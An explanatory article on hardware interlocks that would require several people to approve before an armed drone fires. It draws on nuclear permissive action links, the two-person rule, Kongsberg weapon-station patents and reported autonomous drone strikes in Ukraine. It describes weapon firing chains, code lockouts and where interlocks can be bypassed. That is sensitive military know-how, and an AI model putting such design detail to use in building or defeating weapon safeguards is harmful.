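# Hardware locks that stop an armed drone from firing until several people have authenticated

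## What the lock is and what it is meant to prevent

An interlock is a device that physically prevents an action until set conditions hold. Most kitchens contain one: a microwave oven will not heat with its door ajar, whatever the timer reads, because the door works a switch in the power circuit. A three-person gate applies the same principle to a weapon. It is an interlock in the firing circuit that opens only after three people have each proved who they are and approved the attack. ("Open" means that the firing signal can pass, the reverse of an electrician's open switch.)

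Nuclear weapons have carried related locks for decades. As of December 2026, public sources appear to describe no armed drone in service with a lock that requires three people to authenticate before each engagement, although a classified one could exist. Engineers' knowledge of such a lock comes from proposals, patents, and related equipment such as fuzes and remotely operated guns.

### One drone's firing chain

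For example, a small quadcopter carries a camera, an onboard computer and an explosive charge, and a soldier is at a ground station some kilometres away. The drone's firing chain is the sequence from detecting a target to releasing or detonating the weapon, together with the hardware and software that carry it out.

The chain starts at the camera, which passes images to target-recognition software. The software compares shapes in each image with patterns from its training and outputs a label, such as "truck", with a position and a score for how good the match is. Fire control then works out where to aim and when to release the munition. Gunslinger, a US Army fire-control system, continuously recalculates where a munition would land as the aircraft moves. *Lethal unmanned aerial systems* (DiMartino, Sebasto and Kowal, 2025) describes the Army's work to adapt Gunslinger to small drones.

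Next, the warhead has to be armed. A safe-and-arm device keeps the explosive unable to detonate until late in the flight. *Drone Dominance 'R' Us* (Barth, 2026) describes a new electronic version that the Army is testing for small drones. It identifies which warhead the soldier has attached, adjusts its safety and firing settings to match, and arms in steps, with prompts in the pilot's goggles. Finally, either a dropper releases a grenade, or a one-way drone flies into the target and detonates its own charge.

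One place to put a prohibition in this chain is the software, where a programmer can write a rule between target recognition and fire control that blocks the fire command until an approval has arrived. Such a rule costs little, weighs nothing and can be as subtle as the programmer likes. A much-discussed version, the "ethical governor", would hold an autonomous weapon to the laws of war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses it alongside nuclear locks, notes that several technical challenges remain unsolved. The weakness of any software rule is that it shares a computer with the functions it is supposed to restrain. A programming error can bypass it, an intruder can delete it, and the weapon's owner can remove it on purpose. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), observes that military institutions never planned for equipment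 whose capabilities a software update could expand a week later.

The other place for the lock is the wire that must carry current from fire control to the detonator or release mechanism before the weapon can fire. An open switch on that wire stops the current, so nothing explodes, whatever label the recognition software outputs and however often fire control issues a fire command.

Some existing weapons need more than a trigger press to fire. AeroVironment (2026), a US manufacturer, explains that each press of the fire button on a modern laser weapon starts a series of automated checks, such as whether the beam is pointing away from protected zones, whether the system has a proper lock on the target, and whether the interlock switches are engaged. The company calls each check a "vote", and a single "no vote" prevents the laser from firing. This is a manufacturer's account of its own kind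 of product. The votes it describes all come from subsystems, whereas a three-person gate would also require votes from people.

The patent literature comes closer, but with one operator. In *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement*, software finds and locks on to a target, and an operator at a control panel confirms the engagement. The gun fires only if three signals (activation, arming and trigger) are all present at the fire control system, but one person can supply all three. The operator's console also includes at least one hardware safety barrier. Gunclaims (2026), a digest of firearms patents, summarises a US patent from June 2026 for a drone munition with an encrypted firing code, which also has a single handheld device for the human operator. The patents are evidence that somebody has worked out these designs, but they don't show whether anybody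 has built them.

### Authentication, authorization and the safe state

Authentication is proof that a message or approval comes from a particular person or device. Authorization is the decision, by someone with the authority to make it, that an action may go ahead. Either can occur without the other. If an enemy captures a radio with its cryptographic keys intact, messages from that radio will pass authentication even though nobody with authority has approved anything. If a commander shouts a genuine order over an unprotected channel, the action is authorized, but the receiver can't authenticate the order. A three-person lock requires each person to authorize firing and each approval to be authenticated.

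*LAP* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that operate laboratory instruments, separates human approval from the physical interlock unusually clearly. Before an agent may start a hazardous operation, such as one with high voltage or a powerful laser, it needs a confirmation token signed by a human safety authority. The agent can use the token only once, for one task with exactly the stated settings. The instrument must also report that its physical interlock is in order. The signature records a person's consent, while the interlock report covers the state of the machine, so neither can replace the other. LAP was not designed for weapons, but the same kind of authorization token, a signed message that permits one specified action for a limited time, would carry a person's approval to a drone.

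The safe state is the condition in which the weapon cannot fire, though the drone may go on flying, filming and navigating home. A system is fail-safe if a fault or loss of signal puts it into that state. A simple way to achieve this is to use a switch that lets current through only while it has electrical power. If the battery dies or a cable breaks, a spring returns the switch to the blocking position. The term "fail-safe" here applies only to the weapon, and the aircraft can still fall on someone. A fail-safe weapon will also sometimes not fire when soldiers need it to.

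### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

People who debate armed drones usually classify them by the human's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless a person vetoes the attack, so it would still attack if the operator fell asleep. A third class of weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone being able to approve or veto the attack.

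A weapon can be highly automated and still have a human in the loop. Hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds* reports on a system that, according to the Ukrainian defence minister, automates 95% of an interception. The operator watches the incoming drones, selects one and gives the strike command, and the interceptor does the rest. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, describes trials in which seven companies' drones had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry calls that last phase "fully autonomous" but says in the same announcement that a human still makes the decision to strike. Both statements can be true, because "autonomous" here describes the flying rather than the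 choice of target.

The standard example of the veto arrangement is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly. When more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could, which leaves the operator with a veto at most. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on such weapons, gives this example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". This definition expressly includes operator-supervised weapons (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023), so in American usage a weapon with a human on the loop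 counts as autonomous.

Horowitz would stop describing human control in terms of loops, because he thinks the word implies continuous oversight that even ordinary guided missiles do not have. His standard for human judgment is that an accountable person made an informed decision before the use of force. In his hypothetical example, a commander authorizes the mission and a pilot launches a missile with an AI seeker, which meets this standard even though the missile then finds its own target and nobody can overrule it.

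This disagreement matters to anyone designing a lock because it concerns when the approvals should be given. Three people could authenticate and approve on the runway, the gate could open, and the drone could then pick a target that none of them had seen. All three would have authorized the use of force in Horowitz's sense, but none would have been in the loop for the attack. A three-person gate keeps humans in the loop only if each approval is tied to a particular engagement.

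### What the lock guarantees

The case for the lock rests on the claim that the onboard software cannot fire the weapon without the human approvals, whether that software is faulty, hacked or working as intended.

Each of those adjectives covers a different danger. Faulty software may label a tractor as a tank and send a fire command. Hacked software may send the same command because an intruder wrote it. Intended output is the less obvious case, in which the program works correctly but its makers, or the unit that launched the drone, intended it to attack without anyone's approval. A software rule offers some protection against the first danger, less against the second, and none against the third if the people who want an autonomous attack also control the software.

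For the claim to be true, the onboard computer must be unable to forge an approval. The secrets that produce valid approvals must stay with the three people and off the aircraft, and the circuit that checks the approvals must be separate from the computer that sends the firing command. It must also be impossible to route current around the gap. These conditions are demanding, and a lock doesn't meet them just by being built in hardware.

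Two papers propose using hardware to restrain weapons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests dedicated hardware inside an autonomous weapon, so that a refusal or a revoked permission takes effect even where communications are down. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states may want to prove to each other that their drones are configured to require a human in the loop. A three-person gate is in one respect simpler than the first proposal, because it blocks firing by default and only permission has to be sent.

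The lock can establish only that three particular people approved. It cannot ensure that their decision is wise. If three officers are misled by the same video and all approve, the lock will still open. It also cannot ensure that the target is lawful. International humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and to take precautions. A circuit that verifies signatures has no information about any of this, so the people approving must make these judgments themselves.

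### Two reported attacks without an operator

The danger of a drone killing on its software's output alone was largely hypothetical until two reports in the summer of 2026. The evidence behind the two reports differs greatly in quality.

New Scientist published the earlier case on 10 June 2026 as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), according to the Oxford Internet Institute. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who told a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy about a test of ten quadcopters about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. According to dev.ua's *В Україні повністю автономні дрони знищили росіян, самі обираючи ціль*, the drones were programmed to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets.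 The launching unit had no connection to them and saw no video. Piloted drones sent to check afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", in Kokhanovskyy's words, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

That account comes from one man, who is in the business of making drones, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Since nobody was watching at the moment of attack, even the participants had to infer from the aftermath what the drones had hit. Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, nonetheless treats the deaths as confirmed, and describes a single quadcopter where the other accounts describe ten. The attack may also not have been the first of its kind. A United Nations panel had earlier described Turkish-made drones in Libya that were programmed to attack without any data connection to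 an operator, but Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) pointed out that the panel's report left it unclear whether they had killed anyone.

The second case is better documented. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. That evening the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, put the toll at two dead and nine wounded, according to bigmir)net's *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). The wounded included an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August The New York Times reported that the drone that killed them had chosen its final target by itself.

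Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside them, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said that the minicomputer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could read the stored terrain images and the code showing which kinds of object the system had been trained to attack. Operators had apparently directed the drone to the gas station and left the software to find the propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there without reaching the tanks.

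Physical wreckage and readable code are much stronger evidence than an interview, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. Still, the investigators work for one side in the war, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from two other drones, not the one that killed three people. The missing antennas are the most persuasive detail, because a drone without them cannot receive an order to strike.

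In both cases, somebody in the army wanted a drone that would attack without an operator, and built or launched one. The autonomy was intentional, not the kind of malfunction people usually have in mind when they ask for a lock. A lock protects against such an attack only if the people who want it cannot leave the lock out. Tom's Hardware notes that Ukraine already had a rule against fully autonomous final targeting of humans, and by Kokhanovskyy's account the test went ahead anyway.

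Neither weapon could have worked as designed if it had carried an intact lock requiring three people to approve each engagement. Approvals could not have reached a drone without a link, so the lock would have prevented it from firing. That might have protected the three people in Zaporizhzhia, but it is also the strongest reason for an army whose radio links are being jammed not to fit such a lock. Collecting the three approvals before launch would avoid this problem, but people would again be approving a type of target without knowing who would be hit. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the Zaporizhzhia operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

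## Nuclear weapon locks and the two-person rule

American engineers have been building locks into the firing circuits of nuclear weapons since the early 1960s, and enough of their work is now public to show which ideas lasted. A weapon must always work when someone with authority orders its use and never work otherwise. Weaver calls this the "always/never" problem in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*.

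Safety and reliability conflict because every safeguard is also a part that can break. A switch that blocks the firing signal until it receives a code will prevent an unauthorized explosion, but if it jams, the weapon will also fail to explode in an authorized attack. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, the US laboratory responsible for the arming and safety parts of nuclear weapons, pressed for additional safety switches on missile warheads. The Army objected that an extra switch would reduce reliability.

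Designers accepted a higher dud rate when they expected to have more weapons. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that in the 1940s there was only enough uranium and plutonium for a few bombs, so the designers at Los Alamos aimed for less than one dud in 50,000 uses. In the early 1950s, when a much larger stockpile was expected, a committee relaxed the goal to one in 100, which made the weapons simpler to design and produce.

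The first nuclear bombs needed no lock to prevent an unintended nuclear explosion. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use, so a crash could set off the conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. Inserting the capsule took too long once commanders wanted bombers ready to leave at a moment's notice. From 1957, new weapons had the nuclear material sealed inside, so their safety came to depend on switches.

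### The permissive action link

In December 1960, members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured bases in Europe where allied forces had American nuclear weapons assigned to them, and came home critical of the arrangements for keeping those weapons in American custody. Their scientific adviser on the trip, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos, had recently heard about a switch that Donald Wilkes had invented at Sandia for demolition charges. Many safety switches of the time closed when they detected a launch or a fall, but a demolition charge stays where soldiers put it, so Wilkes's switch responded to a series of electrical pulses instead. Agnew realized that the switch could also control who was able to use a weapon if only certain people had the right series.

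This became the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. It was first called the "prescribed action link", but the military services, which were arguing with civilian officials over control of the weapons, insisted on "permissive".

President Kennedy ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, American and allied, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The programme was to cost about $23 million. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four possible purposes for such a lock, in rising order of difficulty: stopping a single deranged person, meeting the legal and political requirements of US control, preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle, and making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force. Wiesner thought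 the available hardware would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter the troops, but that protection against seizure would need further development.

An electrical PAL is a switch in the arming circuit, the wiring that prepares the warhead to fire. The switch leaves a gap in that circuit until someone enters the right number. Entering the number closes the gap so that arming and firing signals can pass, but does not itself fire the weapon. The electrical version was hard to fit to some bombs, so Wiesner proposed a stopgap for them, a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug.

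Early PALs used four-digit codes, which allow 10,000 combinations. A thief who could try one every ten seconds would get through all of them in about 28 hours. Later versions therefore shut down after a limited number of wrong codes. If the limit were ten, the thief's chance of guessing a random four-digit code would be one in a thousand.

Engineers also worried that someone could work out the code by listening to the noise Wilkes's switch made as it worked. According to Stevens, the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, spent about two weeks trying to pick a prototype and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as Wilkes, was not satisfied with that result and found a way to pick it. Sandia later assigned a separate team to attack its own locks.

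A lock's position matters as much as its code. A lock on the outside of a weapon is easy to add, but someone with tools can go around it. Wiesner recommended building an improved lock into the electronics of all future weapons and researching ways to make a weapon destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. An intruder has to take the weapon apart to reach the wiring beyond a deeply buried lock, which requires time and knowledge and may ruin the weapon. Even so, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control modestly, as measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. Delay is valuable because it should give armed guards time to arrive.

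### Protection against accidents

A PAL is meant to stop unauthorized people from using a weapon. Fires and crashes require different protection, as an accident over Goldsboro, North Carolina, showed on 24 January 1961. A B-52 bomber broke up in flight and released two nuclear bombs, one of which came down under its parachute, much as it would have in an attack. Weaver writes that the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fourth was a simple switch, set to "safe", of a type that moved when it received 28 volts from the aircraft. A loose wire could have supplied that voltage as the aircraft broke up.

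Officials tried to set a limit on this risk, but they expressed it in incompatible ways. Some figures were for one weapon and others for the whole stockpile, and some were per year and others per lifetime. Some assumed that an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, settled the matter in a letter of 14 March 1968, which Stevens reprints. The limits apply to a bomb before it receives its pre-arm signal and to a missile warhead before launch:

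- In normal conditions, the probability that a malfunction causes a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, it must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.

Walske's letter defined conditions as normal if the weapon must still be fully reliable after them, and abnormal if nobody expects it to be. A weapon that has been through a fire, for example, may no longer work, but it must not explode.

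The criteria cover only component malfunctions that occur when the weapon receives no signals other than specified ones, such as those used for monitoring. They set no limit on the chance that a person deliberately misuses the weapon, so engineers cannot use these numbers to state how well a drone's lock resists an impostor.

They were also very hard to verify. There were too few accidents for statistics, and Sandia's safety engineers found that some of the assumptions behind their calculations were wrong. Analysts had assumed, for instance, that a fire would melt soldered joints and break the circuit, but in tests burnt circuit boards behaved unpredictably, and some formed new connections. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) describes the mistake as expecting the accident to create a safety device out of charred insulation and melted solder.

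Sandia's remedy was to make a small part of the weapon predictable and rely only on that part. The parts essential to a nuclear explosion sit behind a barrier that keeps out stray energy. Strong links are the gates in that barrier. They are rugged mechanical devices that open only when they receive a particular pattern of pulses, called a unique signal. A typical pattern has 24 steps with two possible pulses at each, which allows about 16.8 million patterns. Engineers choose one that a short circuit or a vibrating wire is very unlikely to produce. Most strong links lock after one wrong pulse, and no further input can advance or reset them.

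Nuclear weapons generally have two strong links in series, of different types so that one kind of damage is less likely to defeat both. In the first generation, the "intent" link corresponded to a human decision to use the weapon, and the "trajectory" link to the motion of a real delivery.

Any barrier fails if it gets hot enough, so the weapon also contains weak links, which are parts that it needs in order to detonate and that fail early in an accident. One common weak link is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. Its materials melt at a fairly low temperature, so a jet-fuel fire should destroy it while the strong links are still holding, leaving the weapon inert. This works only if the capacitor and the strong links heat up together. In some early designs the capacitor was too far from the strong links, and a local hot spot could have defeated a strong link while the capacitor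 still worked. The technology has remained in use, and Sandia Lab News (2013) reported the completion of the 1,000th strong link for one type of submarine missile warhead.

A unique signal resembles a PAL code, but it has to be improbable rather than secret, because it protects against accidents such as fires, which could produce the signal only by chance. A PAL code must be secret because a thief could otherwise look it up and use it. Sandia kept the two functions in separate hardware and even in separate departments. Stevens gives the practical reason that a safety switch should close as late as possible, once the attack is irrevocable, while a PAL should unlock as soon as possible after authorization arrives, so that the weapon is ready. If a single switch did both jobs, unlocking the weapon early would also remove its protection against accidents.

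Jack Howard, a Sandia executive, made a similar point in a 1967 letter to the physicist Edward Teller. Howard added that a lock can also create a danger, because a PAL's wires give lightning another path into the warhead.

The lock on the B61-5 bomb worked, but NATO's old F-4 fighters could not operate it because they had no equipment for sending the unique signal in flight. The ground crew could have sent the signal while loading the bomb, but the Air Force chose to use a bypass switch on the bomb's case instead. The aircraft therefore stood on peacetime alert with one of the bomb's two safety features disabled. Stevens argued against this and wanted the signal sent as late as the loading procedure allowed.

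### The two-person rule

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. In a 1975 paper that Stevens reprints, he and Marvin Gustavson of the Livermore laboratory described the version then in force. At least two authorized people had to be present and able to see everything anyone did to the weapon. Each had to know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorized step, so a guard who didn't understand the work would not count.

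In this form the rule depends on people paying attention. The procedure for launching a Minuteman, the US land-based nuclear missile, adds hardware that makes it physically difficult for one person to act alone. When an order arrives, the two officers on duty compare its authorization code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. Each officer also has a launch key, and they must turn the keys at the same time in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

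The missile also has to be enabled with a code. Air Force Global Strike Command compares this step to cocking a pistol. The crew's "launch vote" is like pulling the trigger. Some PALs apply the same idea to the weapon itself. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a privately run reference site, they need two different codes, entered at or nearly at the same time, and no one person can arm the weapon. This is the simplest case of the k-of-n rules that a drone's lock might use.

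An officer quoted in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* says there are "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system". That may be true of the hardware, but people have been less dependable. Blair (2015) writes that Minuteman crews routinely violated the two-person rule by sleeping on duty, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored this. He also cites Air Force records, released under freedom of information law, that list nearly 1,500 reportable nuclear weapon incidents between 2009 and 2013. Many were mechanical faults, but some were deliberate violations of safety rules.

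### Were the launch codes set to zeros?

Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer during his Air Force service from 1972 to 1974, according to the National Park Service, and later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. He said that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was 00000000, and that every crew knew it. The lock was part of the missile's launch system, not a PAL inside the warhead. *how likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes an earlier account in which Blair alleged that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, had chosen the zeros to get around the safeguard. In the same account, Blair recalled that Robert McNamara, who had the locks installed when he was defence secretary, was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him.

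When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the story, the Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair answered with documents, including a 1973 technical manual with instructions to keep the eight code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The manual alone doesn't prove his claim, since the zeros could have been a resting position, with crews receiving the real code in wartime. But Blair points out that the launch checklist had no step for entering any other code, and the crew only turned a switch to "enable". A step for inserting an unlock code first appeared in the March 1978 checklist, after new panels had been installed.

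The most useful evidence is a passage Blair quotes from Strategic Air Command's declassified history of 1977. It describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and send it to the crews with the launch order. If the passage is right, the code was in the same room as the people it was supposed to restrain until 1977, so the lock added almost nothing to the two-person rule and the exact digits hardly matter. The Air Force's denial, as quoted, addresses only the claim that the code was all zeros.

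The external code was meant to compensate for a weaker two-person rule. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer launch officers, who would have to be on duty more often, so it decided to let one member of each crew sleep during a shift. Managers had treated a second alert person and a hardware lock as substitutes for each other. Anyone who proposes a three-person gate for drones should expect the same temptation to let approvers be less vigilant because there is a lock, or to simplify the lock because three people must approve.

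### What carries over to drones

Some of the nuclear engineers' methods depend on circumstances that don't apply to drones. Nuclear weapons are few, expensive and guarded, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Armed drones are numerous and cheap, armies lose them every day, and an operator may have only seconds to attack.

On a guarded nuclear weapon, a lock that delays a thief for a few hours is worth having if soldiers will arrive within one hour. Nobody will recover a quadcopter that has crashed behind enemy lines, so its finder can take as long as they like. Protection against seizure was the hardest of Wiesner's four aims to achieve for nuclear weapons, and it is harder still for drones. A realistic aim is that the finder of one drone should learn nothing that helps them to fire another. That means giving each drone different secrets and keeping the secrets that create approvals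 off the aircraft, which is also the lesson of the Minuteman codes. In 1962, Wiesner mentioned separate combinations for separate weapons as an option, though this would make management more complicated.

The accident protection carries over more directly. A drone's lock should open only to a signal that a crash is very unlikely to produce. A steady voltage on a wire fails that test, as Goldsboro showed. The acceptable accident rate needs rethinking, however. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If an army crashed 10,000 armed drones a month, each with a one-in-a-million chance of exploding, it would expect one such explosion about every eight years. That rate would be intolerable for nuclear weapons, but for grenade-sized charges it might be better than ordinary ammunition achieves.

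The "always" requirement is easier to relax. Designers accepted more duds when nuclear weapons became more plentiful, and a drone that fails to fire usually does far less harm to its owner than a failed nuclear weapon would. A drone unit can often send another. The designer of a three-person lock therefore has some room to let it occasionally block a legitimate attack, although soldiers under fire may find that less acceptable.

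The 1962 programme included one weapon with problems similar to a drone's. Davy Crockett was a small, short-range nuclear weapon for infantry near the front line. Wiesner's plan had no specific lock for it, because its small size and possible use so far forward made it especially difficult to lock. Size is less of an obstacle now. By 1998 Sandia was already developing motors 8 millimetres across and 3 millimetres thick for its strong links. Getting a code to a small unit at the front is still difficult. Wiesner accepted that a weapon would not work if its code failed to arrive from headquarters, and proposed that in an emergency headquarters could release the code to the American officer in the field. That would keep the weapon ready for use, but it would give up the central control that the lock was meant to provide. A drone commander whose radio links were being jammed would want the same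 concession.

A three-person gate also cannot copy the PAL's timing. It makes sense to enter a PAL's code early, after which the PAL has no further role. A drone's gate would need the PAL's secrecy, but it must open as late as a strong link does and then shut again, because its approvals have to be tied to a particular engagement.

The two-person rule is the least certain guide for drone locks. Its separate keys should work for three people in three different places, because they do not depend on anyone watching a colleague's hands. But Minuteman officers turn their keys to confirm that an order is genuine. They do not inspect the target, because the president has already decided that the attack is justified. People approving a drone attack would have to judge from a video image whether a figure was a soldier, perhaps in a few seconds. Decades of nuclear practice show that divided keys can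 stop one person from acting alone, but provide no evidence that several people will judge the same image better than one.

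## How a hardware interlock blocks the firing circuit

A remotely operated gun is a closer model for an armed drone than a nuclear missile is, because it may have to fire within seconds, its operator is somewhere else, and software does a growing share of the work. Kongsberg Defence & Aerospace, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, holds a patent on an interlock for such a gun (US patent 11,946,710, April 2024, *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement*). The patent covers a weapon station, a motorized mount for a gun or missiles, on an uncrewed ground vehicle.

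Kongsberg's stations entered service with the US Army's Stryker brigades in the early 2000s, according to its *Remote weapon systems*. Barth (2026) reports in *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* that Army engineers have since demonstrated software that lets a remotely operated station engage drones while its vehicle is moving. Neither fact shows that any station in service contains the patented interlock.

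### PALM, ARM and TRIG

The three signals that the gun needs before it can fire meet at its fire control system, the computer that operates the gun itself.

| Signal | Who or what produces it | Path to the fire control system | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALM (activation) | The operator, through software on the console | Radio to a control unit on the vehicle, then wire | The targeting software may take over the gun |
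| ARM (arming) | The operator, with a physical switch | Radio between two hardware barriers, then wire | The operator approves an attack with this weapon |
| TRIG (trigger) | Targeting software on a separate computer | A connection on the vehicle | Fire now |

While PALM is on, the fire control system treats the targeting software as the gun's operator. Switching PALM off returns the gun to manual control. The name probably comes from the palm switch on a control grip, which a human operator must activate before the controls work.

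The ARM signal carries the human approval and has the most protection. At the operator's end, a hardware barrier, which is a circuit that either passes a signal or blocks it, reads the switch. The switch's position then travels by radio as data packets, with a cryptographic check that exposes any alteration on the way. A second barrier on the vehicle reproduces the signal there. "Hardware" therefore refers to the circuits at each end and not to the radio link between them.

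The path for ARM is also a closed loop. The vehicle measures the state of the arming circuit at the fire control system and sends it back to the console, because flipping the switch does not guarantee that the circuit has changed. The packet may have been lost, or the circuit on the vehicle may have stuck. This feedback matters most when an operator withdraws an approval and needs to know that the gun has disarmed.

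*System and Method for Operating a Safety-Critical Device* (Hellum, Nilssen and Austad, 2015), an earlier Kongsberg application, describes the exchange behind the loop. At fixed intervals the weapon sends the control panel a numbered request, and the panel must reply with the same number and the current position of its switches. An "armed" message delayed several seconds by a congested network carries an old number, so the weapon can recognize it as stale. A missing reply counts as lost contact. Designers can tolerate a small proportion of missing replies (the application's example is two per million), but the weapon then reacts more slowly to a real break in contact.

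In the 2024 design, diagnostics run continuously on every radio channel. A severe fault switches off the barrier for that channel, which removes one of the required signals and puts the gun in its safe state.

A fault could also do the opposite and imitate an approval. *Method and System for Operating a Safety-Critical Device via a Non-Secure Network* (Kongsberg, 2023) describes a stop switch that guards against this with two voltage lines. To enable the weapon, one line must be high and the other low. The reverse pattern disables it. If both lines are high or both are low, the weapon stays off and the operator's indicator light goes out. A power cut would pull both lines low, and a short circuit to the supply might pull both high, so neither can enable the weapon. The pulse pattern that opens a nuclear strong link works in a similar way but is much more complex.

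Kongsberg considered two cheaper arrangements for the 2024 patent but dropped both: running the safety steps as isolated software tasks on the targeting computer, and adding a separate safety card to that computer. In either case, a single unit would still have determined whether the weapon fired.

Industrial engineers often trust software with this kind of job. Several factory safety systems assume that the network is completely unreliable and put all the checks into carefully developed software at either end. In its 2023 application, Kongsberg objects that nobody can verify that the safeguards in such a system are different enough to fail in different ways. The company also states that its own switch exceeds the strictest reliability level in IEC 61508, the main industrial standard for safety electronics. This is the company's own claim, which a patent office would not have tested.

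### One engagement from detection to firing

Suppose the vehicle is monitoring a road. The operator loads the rules for the area, such as which kinds of object to detect and when the software may fire, and then switches on PALM. The software scans its sector, and its neural network flags any object that scores above a set confidence level. In this case it flags an armoured car, and the software refines its aim and locks on.

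It then sends the operator a request for approval, which may contain still images, the type of threat, and a map with the positions of the target, the gun and friendly forces. Kongsberg's design uses stills because live video needs a high-bandwidth radio, which has a relatively short range. The design sends approvals over a second radio that carries less data but keeps contact more reliably. As a result, the operator may have to approve an attack without seeing live video of the target.

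The operator chooses the gun or a missile and turns on the matching ARM signal. The fire control system reports this to the targeting computer, where the software runs three checks before it fires:

- Has it kept its lock on the target, with high confidence, since it sent the request?
- Did the approval arrive within the time limit?
- Has every part of the system stayed in a stable state in the meantime?

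These checks tie the approval to the armoured car. Without them, if the car drove behind a barn and a tractor came out on the other side, the approval could pass to the tractor. For the same reason, the software requires higher tracking confidence while it waits, and the patent suggests also limiting how far the target may move.

If all three checks succeed, the software adjusts its aim, notifies the operator that it is about to fire and sends TRIG. All three signals are now present, and the gun fires. Afterwards the operator receives information about the damage and can switch ARM off.

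The design's weak point is that the checks run inside the targeting software, which the interlock is supposed to restrain. The ARM signal identifies which weapon to arm, but not which target to attack. A fire control system that receives ARM and TRIG together cannot distinguish a trigger meant for the armoured car from one meant for the tractor. The hardware can therefore guarantee that the gun does not fire until a person arms it, but software alone determines what the gun then shoots at. ARM also stays on until the operator switches it off, so faulty software could send a second trigger in the meantime. A lock that ties each approval to one attack would have to check the target outside the targeting software and relock automatically after a single shot.

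### Why three signals are not three people

One operator supplies both PALM and ARM, and software supplies TRIG. Only one person has made a decision about the target.

The operator might not make even one decision per target. The patent lists five levels of autonomy and is meant to cover the top two. At level four, the operator authorizes each engagement. At level five, the operator authorizes a limited set of attacks in advance, for example on one class of object within a defined area, and then supervises. A level-five operator could leave ARM on while the software chose among several vehicles. All three signals would be present for every shot, although nobody had approved the individual targets.

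The 2015 application comes closer to requiring three people. One version has three input devices, each with its own secure channel and barrier circuit, and the weapon works only when all three barriers are active. Designers may add more devices and barriers. Hellum and colleagues write that the same operator or different operators may work the first two devices. If each of the three devices had its own user, they would form a 3-of-3 hardware lock. But in the application's detailed example, one of the three barriers is software, and the weapon accepts a connection from only one controlling user at a time. Anyone else who wants control has to take over that connection, so three people in three places would need a different network design.

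### What fuzes add

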